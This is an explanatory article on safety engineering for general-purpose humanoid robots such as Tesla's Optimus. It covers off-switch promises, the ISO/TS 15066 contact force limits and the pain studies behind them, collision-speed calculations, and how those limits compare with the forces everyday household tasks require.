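# Safety design for general-purpose humanoid robots: off-switches, limited force and useful work

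## What humanoid robots are, and three safety promises made for them

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, two arms with hands, usually two legs, and a head that carries cameras. Its makers call it general-purpose when they intend it for many kinds of physical work instead of one programmed task. Boston Dynamics (Atlas), Agility Robotics (Digit), Figure AI, 1X and Tesla (Optimus) develop such robots. IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022) described Optimus as an autonomous, two-legged "general purpose" humanoid, and found nothing wrong with the first prototype but nothing special about it.

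Humanoid robots are shaped like people for a practical reason. Stairs, door handles, shelves and hand tools suit the human body, so a robot with similar reach and hands can in principle use them as they are.

Engineers call work unstructured when nobody has fixed in advance where the objects are, what order the steps come in, or who will be nearby. A welding arm in a car plant does structured work because every car body arrives at the same spot and the arm repeats the same path. Clearing a kitchen table is unstructured. In a 2022 interview transcribed in Musk Words' *Elon Musk*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and the TED curator Chris Anderson mentioned several household uses for Optimus: tidying up, making dinner, mowing the lawn, playing catch with children and looking after a grandmother. Several of these jobs put the robot within arm's reach of someone, and no designer can list beforehand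 every way they might touch.

### From camera to joint

An actuator is the motor, gears and electronics that move one joint. The 2022 Optimus design had 28 actuators in the body, with only six types to keep costs down, according to *Tesla AI Day 2022* (2022), an engineering.com report. The battery and the main computer sat in the torso. The sensors include cameras and encoders, which measure the angle of each joint.

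These parts work in a loop. The main computer reads the sensors, works out the next movement and sends a command to each actuator. The actuator's electronics turn that command into electric current, the motor turns the current into a twisting force, and the gears multiply that force. The limb moves, the encoders measure the new angles, and the loop repeats many times a second.

Optimus runs on a neural network that Tesla described in 2023 as "trained fully end-to-end: video in, controls out", as quoted in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot's AI progress*. The network learned to pick up a blue block from data, not from a rule written by an engineer. Learning from data makes unstructured work look feasible, but it also means that an assessor cannot find a line in the program that sets how hard the arm may push.

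The usual engineering answer is a safety controller, a separate and much simpler computer that can overrule the main one. It compares a few signals, such as joint speeds and the state of a stop button, with fixed limits, and slows the motors or cuts their power when a reading goes over. It needs no understanding of the task. It should still catch an absurd command from the neural network, provided that the two computers do not share the part that failed. Designs differ in whether they meet that condition. According to TechSpot's *Tesla's AI Day delivers a real Optimus prototype and more FSD updates*, a single Tesla chip in the 2022 Optimus handled vision, audio, communications, real-time decisions and "device security". That phrase probably refers to keeping hackers out, not to protecting bystanders from injury.

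### Force, energy and reliability

Force is a push or a pull, measured in newtons. Holding up one kilogram takes about 10 newtons. In 2021, Tesla specified a robot that could carry 20 kg and deadlift 68 kg, according to CarsGuide. Those loads require about 200 and 670 newtons of upward force.

Torque, or turning effort, is force multiplied by distance from the joint. A robot holding a 20 kg box 60 cm in front of its shoulder needs about 118 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder (20 × 9.81 × 0.6), not counting the weight of the arm. At 30 cm from the shoulder, the same torque produces twice the force, about 390 newtons. The force that a given motor setting exerts on a person therefore depends on where along the arm the person is.

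Kinetic energy, the energy of movement, is half the mass times the square of the speed. A 73 kg robot travelling at five miles an hour (2.2 metres per second) carries about 180 joules, while a 1,800 kg car at 60 miles an hour carries about 650,000. Anderson made the same comparison in the TED interview, saying that a self-driving car that gets it wrong can kill someone, whereas a robot at walking speed does not put lives at stake. He has a point about collisions with a standing adult, since the car carries more than three thousand times as much energy. But a low top speed does little to prevent clamping injuries, which come from sustained force. A hand that closes on a wrist, or a body that leans on someone against a wall, can cause injury while hardly moving.

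A safety function is any function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as a speed limit, a force limit or a stop. Its performance level rates how reliably it works, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). The international standard ISO 13849-1 ties each level to the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At level d, that probability is between one in ten million and one in a million.

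One failure in a million hours means about one every 114 years of continuous running for each robot. In a fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night, a function at the weak end of level d would fail somewhere about every four days. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the wrong place while the function is out of order. Still, a maker who plans to build tens of thousands of robots has to interpret these grades differently than a factory with six robot arms does.

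### Fences, power cut-offs and force-limited arms

Industrial robots became safer largely because people died. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts three early deaths. In January 1979, a one-ton transfer vehicle at a Ford plant in Michigan crushed Robert Williams, aged 25, from behind after he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. Half an hour passed before anyone found him. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died after he climbed over the fence around a robot arm and accidentally started it. In 1984, a die-casting operator in the United States, who had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought was the safe end, crushed him.

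The fence was the simplest remedy because it kept people out of the robot's reach. Engineers then wired the fence to the power supply, so that opening the gate switched the robot off. This protects people only if they enter through the gate or someone nearby knows to open it. Urada's plant already had such a cut-off, but he went over the fence. His colleagues could not stop the arm because they did not know the controls or realise that opening the fence would have switched it off.

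From the late 2000s, manufacturers also sold collaborative robots, or "cobots", which are light arms that move slowly, sense contact and limit how hard they push, so that they can work beside people without a fence. Engineers call this method power and force limiting. It makes contact tolerable, whereas a fence and gate switch prevent it, but such arms are usually weaker and slower than fenced ones.

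Fences, power cut-offs and force limits do not fit humanoids neatly. A fence defeats the purpose of a machine built for places full of people. Cutting the power works well on an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot is dynamically stable, meaning that it must keep balancing under power or it falls. It can also lose its balance with the power on. Fortune (2025) described an Optimus that fell over backwards while handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025. Force limiting looks like the natural choice, but it was developed for arms with a fixed base, a known reach and a known job.

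A robot's job affects how its safety can be checked. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (updated in 2025), has one part for the robot as built and another for the complete system it is installed in. The integrator, who installs the system and knows the task, can therefore check the gripper, the workpiece and the likely contacts on site. But a general-purpose humanoid may carry a laundry basket in the morning and a kitchen knife in the afternoon. Either its manufacturer must foresee far more than the maker of a robot arm had to, or the household must do the integrator's work, which seems hopeless.

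### What Tesla promised

Musk first addressed safety before he had a robot. He made his promises in four public statements between 2021 and 2023, and each promise corresponds to something an engineer could in principle build and an assessor could test.

Musk made the promise about strength at Tesla's first AI Day, on 19 August 2021. He said the robot would be slow and weak enough that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it" (quoted in CarsGuide), and gave its speed as about five miles an hour. At that point the robot was "just someone in a robot suit", as he admitted a year later in Robotics 24/7's *Tesla Shares More Details About Optimus Humanoid Robot* (2022).

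A testable definition of "overpowerable" is weak enough that an adult can push the robot away, hold it back or break its grip. CarsGuide was doubtful from the start and called a machine of 172 cm and 57 kg with a 68 kg deadlift "neither a small nor weak robot". None of the figures published later indicated a weaker one. The 2022 prototype weighed 73 kg, more than a quarter above the original figure, and Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk unveils Optimus Tesla Bot for high volume and low cost* (2022) reported that two of its main leg actuators could lift 500 kg. That figure describes the actuator on its own, and the leg works as a lever that delivers much less force at the foot. A struggle would also depend mainly on the robot's arms, its hands and the weight behind them.

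Whether someone can outrun or overpower the robot also depends on the person. A fit adult can outrun a machine moving at five miles an hour. Eight months later, Musk imagined the robot looking after a grandmother, who probably could not outrun it and would not be able to overpower it.

Musk made the promise about a chip in the TED interview, recorded at Tesla's Texas factory on 6 April 2022, according to TEDxTallinn's *A future worth getting excited about*. He thought it would be important for each robot to carry a "localized ROM chip" that nobody could update remotely, to avoid a "dystopian situation". ROM is read-only memory, whose contents the manufacturer fixes. The robot would stop if "anyone" called out "stop", not only its owner.

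The sentence combines two separate ideas. The first is non-updatable firmware, which is low-level software that no remote update can alter, whether the update comes from Tesla or from an intruder who has taken over Tesla's servers. The second is a voice command that any bystander can use. A designer could build the firmware without the voice command, for example as a red button wired to a fixed chip, or the voice command without the firmware, as in an ordinary voice assistant that Tesla updates every month.

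Musk was also stating an intention. In both Musk Words and Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price*, he introduces the chip as one of the things he thinks will be important. Quartz summarized this by saying that "he's implementing safety features" of this kind, so anyone who read only the summary would have believed the work was under way.

The promise about the off-switch came in two parts. At the second AI Day, on 30 September 2022, Musk told the audience that Tesla wanted to be careful that "we don't go down the Terminator path". *No Terminator* (2022), AFP's 1 October report as carried by The Vibes, adds that Tesla was building in safeguards, including a stop button that nobody could tamper with. The report only paraphrases Musk on the button, so his exact claim is uncertain, as is the kind of tampering he had in mind. He could have meant tampering by a careless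 owner, a hacker or the robot's own software, though the mention of the Terminator suggests the software.

A year later, the worry was about Tesla itself. In September 2023 the company released a video of Optimus stretching and turning, which showed a red button on the back of its neck. Musk then wrote on X that owners would have several ways to pause the robot or switch it off, including a remote control and a phone. According to Tesla Oracle, a Tesla enthusiast site, the user's decision would be final, and the company would have no override. This is again a paraphrase, but it is the most specific of the four statements about who outranks whom.

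The statements, as these outlets reported them, give no maximum force, stopping time or performance level. Without such figures, "overpower" and "stop" express only a general aim, and two engineers could follow them in good faith and build very different robots.

The evidence that Tesla built what Musk described is thin. The robot had a button on its neck in 2023, but a picture of it does not show what the button disconnects. Tesla's 2022 specification listed "safety & security features" next to audio in a row of miscellaneous items. Tesla Oracle described these as hardware and software systems in the torso, meant to protect the robot and the people around it. That description could equally fit a fixed safety chip or a fuse and a password. To settle the matter, a document would need to name the chip, explain what it can cut off, and give the result of a test.

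### Optimus in late 2026

Tesla's Optimus, first shown as a costume, is now in production. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Tesla announced its first production-quality robots on 21 October 2026. They were made in the part of its Fremont, California, factory that used to make the Model S and Model X. Tesla did not disclose how many it had made. Musk expected deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 and told investors not to count on large sales that year. He named AI ability, mechanical reliability and service life as the unsolved problems, and the hand remains the hardest piece of hardware.

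Safety at close quarters will matter well before those deliveries. On the same earnings call, Musk said he wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what he calls an Optimus Academy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). The robots are to learn by trial and error, so they will make movements that nobody planned. Any employee working beside them will depend on whatever limits Tesla has put beneath the learning software.

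The design is still changing, too. Tesla plans to fit a new main chip, AI5, in about April 2027, and Musk said production of 20,000 robots a week is at least another year away because engineers are still refining some parts. Tesla therefore still has time to add a fixed safety chip or weaken an arm, and either change will cost less now than once production is at full speed.

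## Deciding how hard a robot may hit or press a person

Anyone who wants to weaken a robot's arm has to choose a maximum force, and Musk didn't give one. The closest thing to an accepted limit comes from factories. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It lists the maximum force and pressure a robot may apply to each region of the body. A designer who uses power and force limiting keeps every contact below these values.

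### From a list of contacts to a limit

An assessor starts by writing down which part of the robot could touch which part of a person, and how. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists the situations to expect in a factory. A worker may reach into the work area on purpose or by reflex, lean over to watch, clear a fault or grab at a falling part. The arm, the tool or the workpiece may also bump into someone.

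The assessor then sorts the contacts into two kinds. A transient contact is a brief blow after which the body part can move away. ISO/TS 15066 counts a contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second. A quasi-static contact presses or clamps a body part that cannot move away, such as a hand between a gripper and a table. Flesh tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one, so most body regions have a higher limit for transient contact.

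The last step is to look up the limit. These are the values for four regions, with the stiffness that DGUV assigns to each for measuring purposes:

| Body region | Limit for clamping or pressing | Limit for a brief blow | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm |

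The limit for a blow is twice the limit for pressing, except on the skull and face, where the limit is no higher for a brief blow. DGUV treats the head limits as a last resort. It says that the layout of the workplace should prevent contact with the head, and that the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

Each region also has a pressure limit, and the robot must stay within both limits. At the breastbone, the pressure limit for clamping is 120 newtons per square centimetre. A padded forearm spreads its push over a large area, so it would reach the 140 N force limit first. The corner of a box might touch only a fifth of a square centimetre, so it would reach the pressure limit at about 24 N.

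### The experiments behind the numbers

The pressure limits, unlike the force limits, come from a study at the University of Mainz with 100 adults, some from industry and some from the general public. The researchers slowly pressed a small, angular plunger against 29 places on the body until the pressure began to hurt. The limit is the third quartile of the results, which means three quarters of the recorded pain thresholds lay at or below it. At the limit, most people would therefore already feel some pain.

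To set the force limits, the insurers' research institute searched 180 published sources for the force below which not even minor injury occurs. The decision to double the limits for brief blows was based on two older papers. Fraunhofer researchers later pointed out in a DGUV report that no one had verified the existing limits in experiments with human subjects.

Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe tests they ran between 2015 and 2019 on five groups of 11 to 41 volunteers, all of working age and cleared by physicians. To measure clamping, a supervisor turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against a marked spot. The volunteer held a switch and, at the first slight pain, pressed it further to make the rod spring back. To measure blows, the supervisor strapped the body part in place and let a pendulum of roughly 6 or 16 kg swing into it. Each swing was a little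 faster, up to 1.25 metres per second, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before the blow. The physicians ruled out any test on the neck muscle, because a load there could affect vital nerves and make someone faint.

The chest was much more sensitive than the limits in ISO/TS 15066 imply. Limits based on these tests would be 90 N for clamping and 110 N for a blow at the breastbone, compared with 140 and 280 N in the specification. The researchers recorded 39 thresholds there for a blow with a soft, blunt object, and the highest was 240 N. A robot that hits someone's chest with the permitted 280 N would therefore have hurt practically everyone in the group. At the temple, the new limits would be 70 and 80 N, compared with 130 N in the specification. The palm, however, tolerated blows of 360 to 480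 N, more than the permitted 280 N.

Pain thresholds also varied widely between people. One volunteer felt pain at the breastbone under a clamping force of 10 N, another only at 158 N. The shape of the object mattered nearly as much as the part of the body it touched. On the back of the weaker hand, the limit for a blow was about 250 N with foam and 114 N with an aluminium block whose edge had a radius of 2 mm.

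None of this shows that 280 N on the chest causes injury. Pain usually begins well before damage, so a pain limit can serve as a cautious substitute for an injury limit. Pain limits are also more practical to measure, because researchers can ask volunteers to say when something starts to hurt but cannot keep going until they are injured. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that injury data come mainly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruising. The table in ISO/TS 15066 bases its pressure limits on pain and its force limits on injury. That probably explains part of the gap at the chest, but it also means that nobody should describe 280 N as painless.

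Behrens and Pliske strongly recommended their own values for future standards, but ISO kept the old ones when it revised ISO 10218-2, the part on complete installations. The revision absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, and Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits went into Annex M unchanged. The annex is informative, which means it offers guidance rather than requirements. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because only a particular use of a robot can be shown to be safe for contact, not the robot alone. Its scope excludes consumer products, places open to the public, and any situation in which people other than working adults have access (ISO, 2025). The maker of a household humanoid can therefore use the limits, but cannot claim to meet the standard by doing so.

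### From a force limit to a speed limit

Designers usually limit the force of a collision by calculating the highest speed at which the robot may be moving when it touches someone. The robot cannot limit the force by reacting after it appears, because in a hard collision the force peaks within milliseconds.

The calculation treats the collision as two masses, the moving part of the robot and the body part it hits, with a spring between them. The spring represents the flesh and has stiffness k. Each mass is an effective mass, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision. A hand counts as 0.6 kg, while a thigh counts as 75 kg because a standing person cannot pull a leg out of the way, so the whole body resists. In ISO/TS 15066, the robot's effective mass is the load plus half the mass of all its moving parts.

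Suppose the robot part arrives at speed v while the person stands still. The flesh compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force F is at its peak. Conservation of momentum fixes the shared speed, and from it follows the kinetic energy that has gone into the flesh:

E = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

A spring compressed to a force F stores the energy

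E = F²/2k

Setting the two equal and solving for the speed gives

v = F/√(μk)

Whether the robot then bounces off or keeps pushing makes no difference to this result, because the peak has already passed.

For example, an arm with 8 kg of moving parts might hit a person in the chest. The limit F is 280 N, k is 25 N/mm (25,000 newtons per metre), and the chest's effective mass is 40 kg. The empty arm's effective mass is 4 kg, so μ is 3.64 kg and the arm may move at 0.93 metres per second. A 10 kg load raises the arm's effective mass to 14 kg and μ to 10.4 kg, which lowers the permitted speed to 0.55 metres per second. The load more than triples the arm's effective mass but cuts the permitted speed by only about two fifths, because that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of μ.

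With these values, the chest may absorb 1.6 joules, less than a hundredth of the kinetic energy the 73 kg Optimus would have at full walking speed. Stretching the formula to cover the whole walking robot, with half its mass counted, gives a chest limit of about 0.4 metres per second. This is less than a fifth of the speed Musk announced in 2021, so a robot that a fit adult can outrun may still walk far too fast to bump into people safely.

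The speed in the formula is the relative speed between the robot and the person. Someone who walks into a stationary arm at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second therefore exceeds the 0.93 metres per second allowed for the empty arm, even if the robot is working correctly.

### When the body part cannot move away

The formula's error is largest for trapped hands. A free hand is light and moves away when struck, so the same empty arm may hit it at 1.4 metres per second. A hand resting on a worktop cannot move away, so it behaves as if it were infinitely heavy. μ then becomes the full 4 kg of the arm, and the permitted speed drops to 0.51 metres per second, or to 0.26 metres per second under the lower limit of 140 N for lasting pressure.

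Which of these speeds applies depends on how the assessor reads the specification, ISO/TS 15066. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that it defines the two kinds of contact in two conflicting ways. One definition depends on whether the body part can recoil, and the other also depends on how long the contact lasts. When an arm strikes a person's hand against a table and immediately pulls back, the contact fits neither kind properly, although most modern cobots are built to react this way.

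The team applied the interpretations to four commercial robot arms. If the assessor calls the contact transient and uses the 0.6 kg hand, the arms may move at about 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second. The team did not test these speeds because it expected forces above its measuring device's 500 N limit. With an infinitely heavy hand, the permitted speeds were 0.28 to 0.40 metres per second. The force at those speeds should have been 280 N, but the measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N, depending on the arm and on where in its reach contact occurred.

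A better estimate of the robot's mass did not help. For one arm, made by Franka Emika, the researchers could calculate the effective mass from the arm's exact posture. This gave 2.9 kg instead of 5.5 kg, so the formula allowed a higher speed, and the force on the hand in the central position rose from 289 N to 413 N. At the back, though, the real forces were mostly lower than predicted. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that assessors should measure such forces instead of calculating them.

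A robot that traps a person's hand has very little time to react. At a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the force reaches 280 N after 3.7 mm of compression, and an arm moving at half a metre per second covers that distance in less than eight milliseconds. The force will keep rising unless the robot has detected the contact and nearly stopped by then.

### What the crash tests showed

Before ISO/TS 15066 existed, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007) at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, studied the risk of serious injury from robots. For *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, they tested robots at the car crash-test facilities of the German automobile club ADAC. They studied unexpected, rigid, head-on impacts, excluding sharp edges, and rated the results with severity indices from car safety. One was the Head Injury Criterion, which estimates the risk of head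 injury from the head's acceleration.

According to DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007), no robot exceeded the critical thresholds of these indices. This was because robots move much more slowly than cars in crash tests. Per kilogram, an arm moving at 2 metres per second has about a fiftieth of the kinetic energy of a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour.

This is reassuring about brain injury, but a test that every robot passes cannot distinguish a safe design from a dangerous one. DLR itself judged the car indices unsuitable for robots. A company that advertises a low head-injury score for its humanoid has shown little about whether the robot could break a nose or crush a finger.

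In a follow-up paper, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger noted that even the fastest possible collision detection would not lower the injury indicators in very rigid impacts with the head. Based on the spring model, this is probably because the skull is six times as stiff as the chest, so a hard blow ends too quickly for the motors to respond usefully. The robot therefore has to be moving at a safe speed before contact.

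*The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2008), by the same team, compared several robots in blunt blows to people who were free to recoil. In such blows, extra robot mass matters less and less. By the formula above, the 4 kg arm may strike a chest at up to 0.93 metres per second, and a machine of unlimited mass could still do so at up to 0.28, because the person is pushed aside and absorbs only part of the energy. Force keeps rising with speed, doubling each time the speed doubles.

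Recoil protects a person hit by a robot, but someone clamped against a wall cannot recoil. Every additional kilogram of robot mass then has its full effect on the impact, and a heavy robot takes longer to stop. DLR identified clamping as the danger to concentrate on for larger robots because of their braking distance.

### Where humanoids strain the method

A factory assessor can often narrow the list of possible contacts to a handful, but a humanoid has two moving arms, about ten fingers, a torso, knees and a head, and it can approach a person from any side. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a safe speed for one contact point on one body part. At that rate, testing twenty contact points against the standard's twelve body regions would take about 209 hours for a single movement with a single load. They considered flexible use uneconomical if each change to a workcell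 required half a day or more of measurements, so repeating a month of measurements each time a household robot learns a new task would be impractical.

The object a robot holds matters at least as much as the robot itself. ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and treats sharp contact as something to avoid altogether. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a "wimpy" robot "manipulating a knife" is "an acceptable collaborative application". A knife point touches so little skin that it exceeds the pressure limit at almost any force. A force limit doesn't help with a pan of hot oil either, because a nudge far below 280 N is enough to spill it. DGUV considers large, heavy or angular workpieces unsuitable for this kind of robot, which would exclude a good deal of ordinary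 housework, such as moving a chair.

All the volunteers were adults, and the Fraunhofer volunteers were also of working age and in good health. A child's ribs and skull differ from an adult's, and the table has no column for children. A three-year-old is about 95 cm tall, so a robot working at a kitchen counter has its hands at the height of the child's face. Factories plan a robot's path to avoid people's heads, but that works only if the heads stay in one place.

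A robot can also injure old people by pushing them over. A 60 kg woman who stands upright, and neither leans into a push nor steps back, will tip over at about 50 N at chest height (589 N of weight, acting about 10 cm in front of her heels, against a push 1.2 m above the floor). The table's limit for a lasting push on the chest is 140 N. DGUV separately requires that a robot not knock the operator over, but a robot could stay within every limit in the table and still knock someone down and break their hip.

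There is still little guidance specific to humanoid robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that the key safety standards lag behind the technology.

### Are the limits too strict or too lax?

Engineers who find the limits too strict have a good case when the person is free to move. Zanella and colleagues calculated permitted speeds for an unloaded Franka arm in many postures. When they used the arm's real effective mass and ruled out clamping, it could strike a chest at 1.5 metres per second on average. The specification's rule, which estimates effective mass as half the moving mass, reduced that speed to 57 per cent of its value. The speed fell most when the robot could not tell which part of the body it was about to touch, because it then had to use the limit for the face, about 0.15 metres per second,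 or 0.10 if the face might be trapped. At 0.10 metres per second, moving a plate 60 cm across a table takes six seconds. A robot that could identify the body part and detect that nothing was behind the person could move more than ten times as fast.

A more basic objection is that a rule against causing even the onset of pain holds robots to a stricter standard than we apply to a colleague carrying a box. People bump into doors and each other and put up with it. If the rule makes the robot useless, people will go on lifting heavy things themselves and hurting their backs.

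The argument that the limits are too lax rests mostly on measurements. The chest limit for a blow is above every threshold the Fraunhofer team recorded at the breastbone. With the team's figure of 110 N in the formula, the arm in the example above could move at only 0.37 metres per second empty and 0.22 with the load. Measured forces on a trapped hand were up to half again as high as predicted. The half-mass rule also omits reflected inertia, the resistance of the motors' rotors transmitted through the gears, so a lightweight arm can strike harder than its weight suggests. Zanella and colleagues add that the standards give little guidance on long or repeated contact, where strain builds up without any single push being too hard. A robot helping someone out of a chair makes this kind of contact.

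The evidence that the limits are too lax seems stronger for the chest and trapped hands, which matter most in a home, and the evidence that they are too strict is strongest for free blows to the arms and back. A designer therefore has reason to lower some limits and raise others, but lowering them is easier. A lower chest limit requires changing one value in the safety controller. To use a higher limit for the back, the robot must reliably detect that it is facing a person's back, that no child is standing in front of it and that there is no wall on the far side of the person. Its cameras and vision software then become part of a safety function that somebody has to certify.

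## Comparing the limit with the force that useful work needs

A household robot that never pushed or pulled with more than 140 N, the limit for pressing on a person's chest or hand, could open nearly every door in a house. But it could not lift a heavy box, slide a chest of drawers across a room or take a person's weight to help them out of bed. Keeping the robot harmless therefore limits its usefulness much more for lifting than for most other housework.

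### What ordinary tasks take

In *VidForce*, Mohiuddin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate from video how hard a robot must pull to open something, and checked some of its estimates on kitchen appliances with a luggage scale. The refrigerator took 25.5 N, the freezer drawer 28.9 N, the oven door 47.1 N and the dishwasher 49.0 N. In their test recordings from a force-measuring gripper, drawers took between 9.6 and 23.2 N, and cupboard doors typically took about 8 N. A spring-loaded door takes about 60 N.

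Other people's refrigerators can be much harder to open. A team at the University at Buffalo measured about 150 of them because older and disabled people living alone had trouble opening theirs. Breaking the magnetic seal took between 6 and 26 pounds of force (27 to 116 N). Cooling also lowers the air pressure inside, so the first opening of the morning takes about 20 per cent more force. The refrigerator that was hardest to open would then need 139 N, one newton below the chest limit.

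For heavier work, the force can be calculated from the weight, as in the last four rows of this table. The chest of drawers weighs 40 kg, and the friction when it slides is 0.4 times its weight.

| Task | Force needed | Within 65 N (face)? | Within 140 N (chest, hand)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a cupboard | 8 N | Yes | Yes |
| Opening a drawer | 10–23 N | Yes | Yes |
| Opening an oven or dishwasher | 47–49 N | Yes | Yes |
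| Opening a spring-loaded door | 60 N | Yes | Yes |
| Opening a refrigerator | 26–139 N | Not always | Yes, just |
| Holding an 8 kg shopping bag | 78 N | No | Yes |
| Sliding a chest of drawers | 157 N | No | No |
| Holding a 50-pound (22.7 kg) box | 223 N | No | No |
| Holding up a 60 kg person | 589 N | No | No |

A robot cannot rely on a single force value for all drawers. Mohiuddin and colleagues found that resistance varied by a factor of two or more across the middle half of the recordings for drawers, cupboard doors and oven doors of the same type. People who pulled drawers open faster also needed a higher peak force, so a robot that pulls slowly can use a little less force.

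A low force at the robot's hand can become a high force on a person. If a robot pushes a door closed with 20 N at a handle 80 cm from the hinge, and a child's finger is in the gap 2 cm from the hinge, the door acts as a lever and squeezes the finger with about 800 N. The robot hasn't touched the child, and its 20 N push is well below every limit in the contact table. People also injure fingers this way, but they usually check the gap before closing a door.

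### A 50-pound box against a 140 N limit

*Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Digit 5, which Agility Robotics introduced in September 2026, can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg. Holding that load takes 22.7 × 9.81 = 223 N, which is 59 per cent more than the force allowed on a clamped chest. The strength needed for this job therefore appears to exceed the limit even before the robot moves.

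But the comparison mixes up different quantities. While the robot holds the box still, its upward force of 223 N balances the box's weight and doesn't push on someone standing in front of the robot. Lifting force, clamping force and impact energy can have separate limits. For example, a controller could allow 223 N upwards on a load it has weighed, but only 50 N in any horizontal direction.

Mohiuddin and colleagues showed in simulation that pulls with the same peak force can produce very different impact energies. When they opened an empty drawer with a constant pull, it kept accelerating and hit the end of its travel with 1.14 joules. When the pull rose and fell as in a human demonstration, the drawer arrived with practically no energy. The difference is large compared with the 1.6 joules that the chest in the earlier collision example may absorb.

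The speed limit for the loaded robot follows from the same collision formula. Light arms with a combined effective mass of 4 kg may strike a chest at up to 0.93 metres per second when empty, but only 0.44 when carrying the 50-pound box. If the robot walks into someone, part of its body weight also counts. Including half of the 65 kg that an earlier Digit weighed, plus the box, lowers the limit to 0.37 metres per second. So the robot may be strong enough for the job if it stays within these speed limits.

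The separation between these quantities can fail in several ways, though, and one of them depends on how the robot holds the box. If it squeezes the box between its palms, friction alone has to carry the weight. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each palm must press with 223 N:

squeeze = weight / (2 × friction coefficient) = 223 / (2 × 0.5) = 223 N

A person's hand caught between the robot's palm and the box would take the full force, which is well over the hand's 140 N limit. If the robot instead supports the box from below, each palm carries about 112 N, which is within the limit as long as no hard edge concentrates the pressure.

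The box can also slip. If the motors keep pushing upwards with 223 N, arms with an effective mass of 4 kg accelerate at 56 metres per second squared. After 20 milliseconds they are moving at 1.1 metres per second, which is faster than an empty arm is allowed to hit a chest. If the robot sets the box down on someone's foot and lets go, the foot bears 223 N however weak the motors are. Weaker motors would make this accident more likely, because the robot would have less spare strength to hold the box up.

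### Who could overpower the robot?

Tesla's 2021 figures for the robot's strength differ widely. The announced loads come to about 200 N for carrying and 670 N for the deadlift. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk’s building Tesla Bots now, but don’t panic* also gives 10 pounds, or 44 N, with the arms extended. It reports that Musk couldn't help laughing when he said that people could most likely overpower the robot.

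The deadlift figure is the least relevant of these to a struggle, because the arms hang straight down and the legs and back supply most of the force. The 44 N figure is more useful, but it covers only lifting. When an outstretched arm pushes straight ahead, the force runs along the arm and through the shoulder, which needs hardly any torque, so how hard the robot can push depends mostly on its weight and footing.

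A 57 kg robot standing upright with its centre of mass 10 cm in front of its heels would tip over backwards if it pushed steadily with more than about 47 N at a height of 1.2 m. With one foot planted 30 cm behind its centre of mass, it could push with 140 N. Most adults could probably shove such a robot away, but it might then fall to the floor or onto someone.

A better test is whether a person can hold the robot back. Das and Wang, in *Isometric Pull-Push Strengths in Workspace*, measured how hard people can pull without moving. The greatest pull was 400 N for men, and for women 222 N sitting and 244 N standing. Both sexes were strongest when reaching straight up above the shoulder, which is rarely where someone would need to grab a robot. People also tire within seconds at full effort, whereas a motor can keep pulling until it overheats or the battery runs down.

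Strength declines considerably with age. Tomkinson, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *International norms for adult handgrip strength*, pooled measurements from 2.4 million adults in 69 countries and regions. Median grip strength falls from 49.7 kg at age 30–34 to 32.3 kg at 80–84 in men, and from 29.7 to 20.4 kg in women. If pulling strength falls in proportion to grip strength, a typical woman in her early eighties can pull with about 150 N, and a woman at the fifth percentile of that age group, whose grip is 10.7 kg, can pull with about 80 N.

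Some children are about as strong as that. *A Study of the Strength Capabilities of Children Ages Two Through Six* (Brown, Buchanan and Mandel, 1973) tested 556 children near Washington, who pushed and pulled a lever while coloured lights showed them how well they were doing. The average three-year-old pushed with 74 N (girls) or 81 N (boys) and pulled with about 121 N. Two-year-olds pushed with 48 N or 62 N. They used both hands, and sometimes knees and feet, because the researchers could not get them to stick to one method. A child whose arm is in a robot's grip may well manage less. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has since funded a larger study, and considers the existing data so sparse that even 25 children per age group would be a substantial improvement.

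The weakest adults are weaker than these children. The US *1991 ADA Standards for Accessible Design* note that most people with disabilities can push or pull with at least 5 pounds of force (22 N) from a stationary position, but a few cannot manage 3 pounds (about 13 N).

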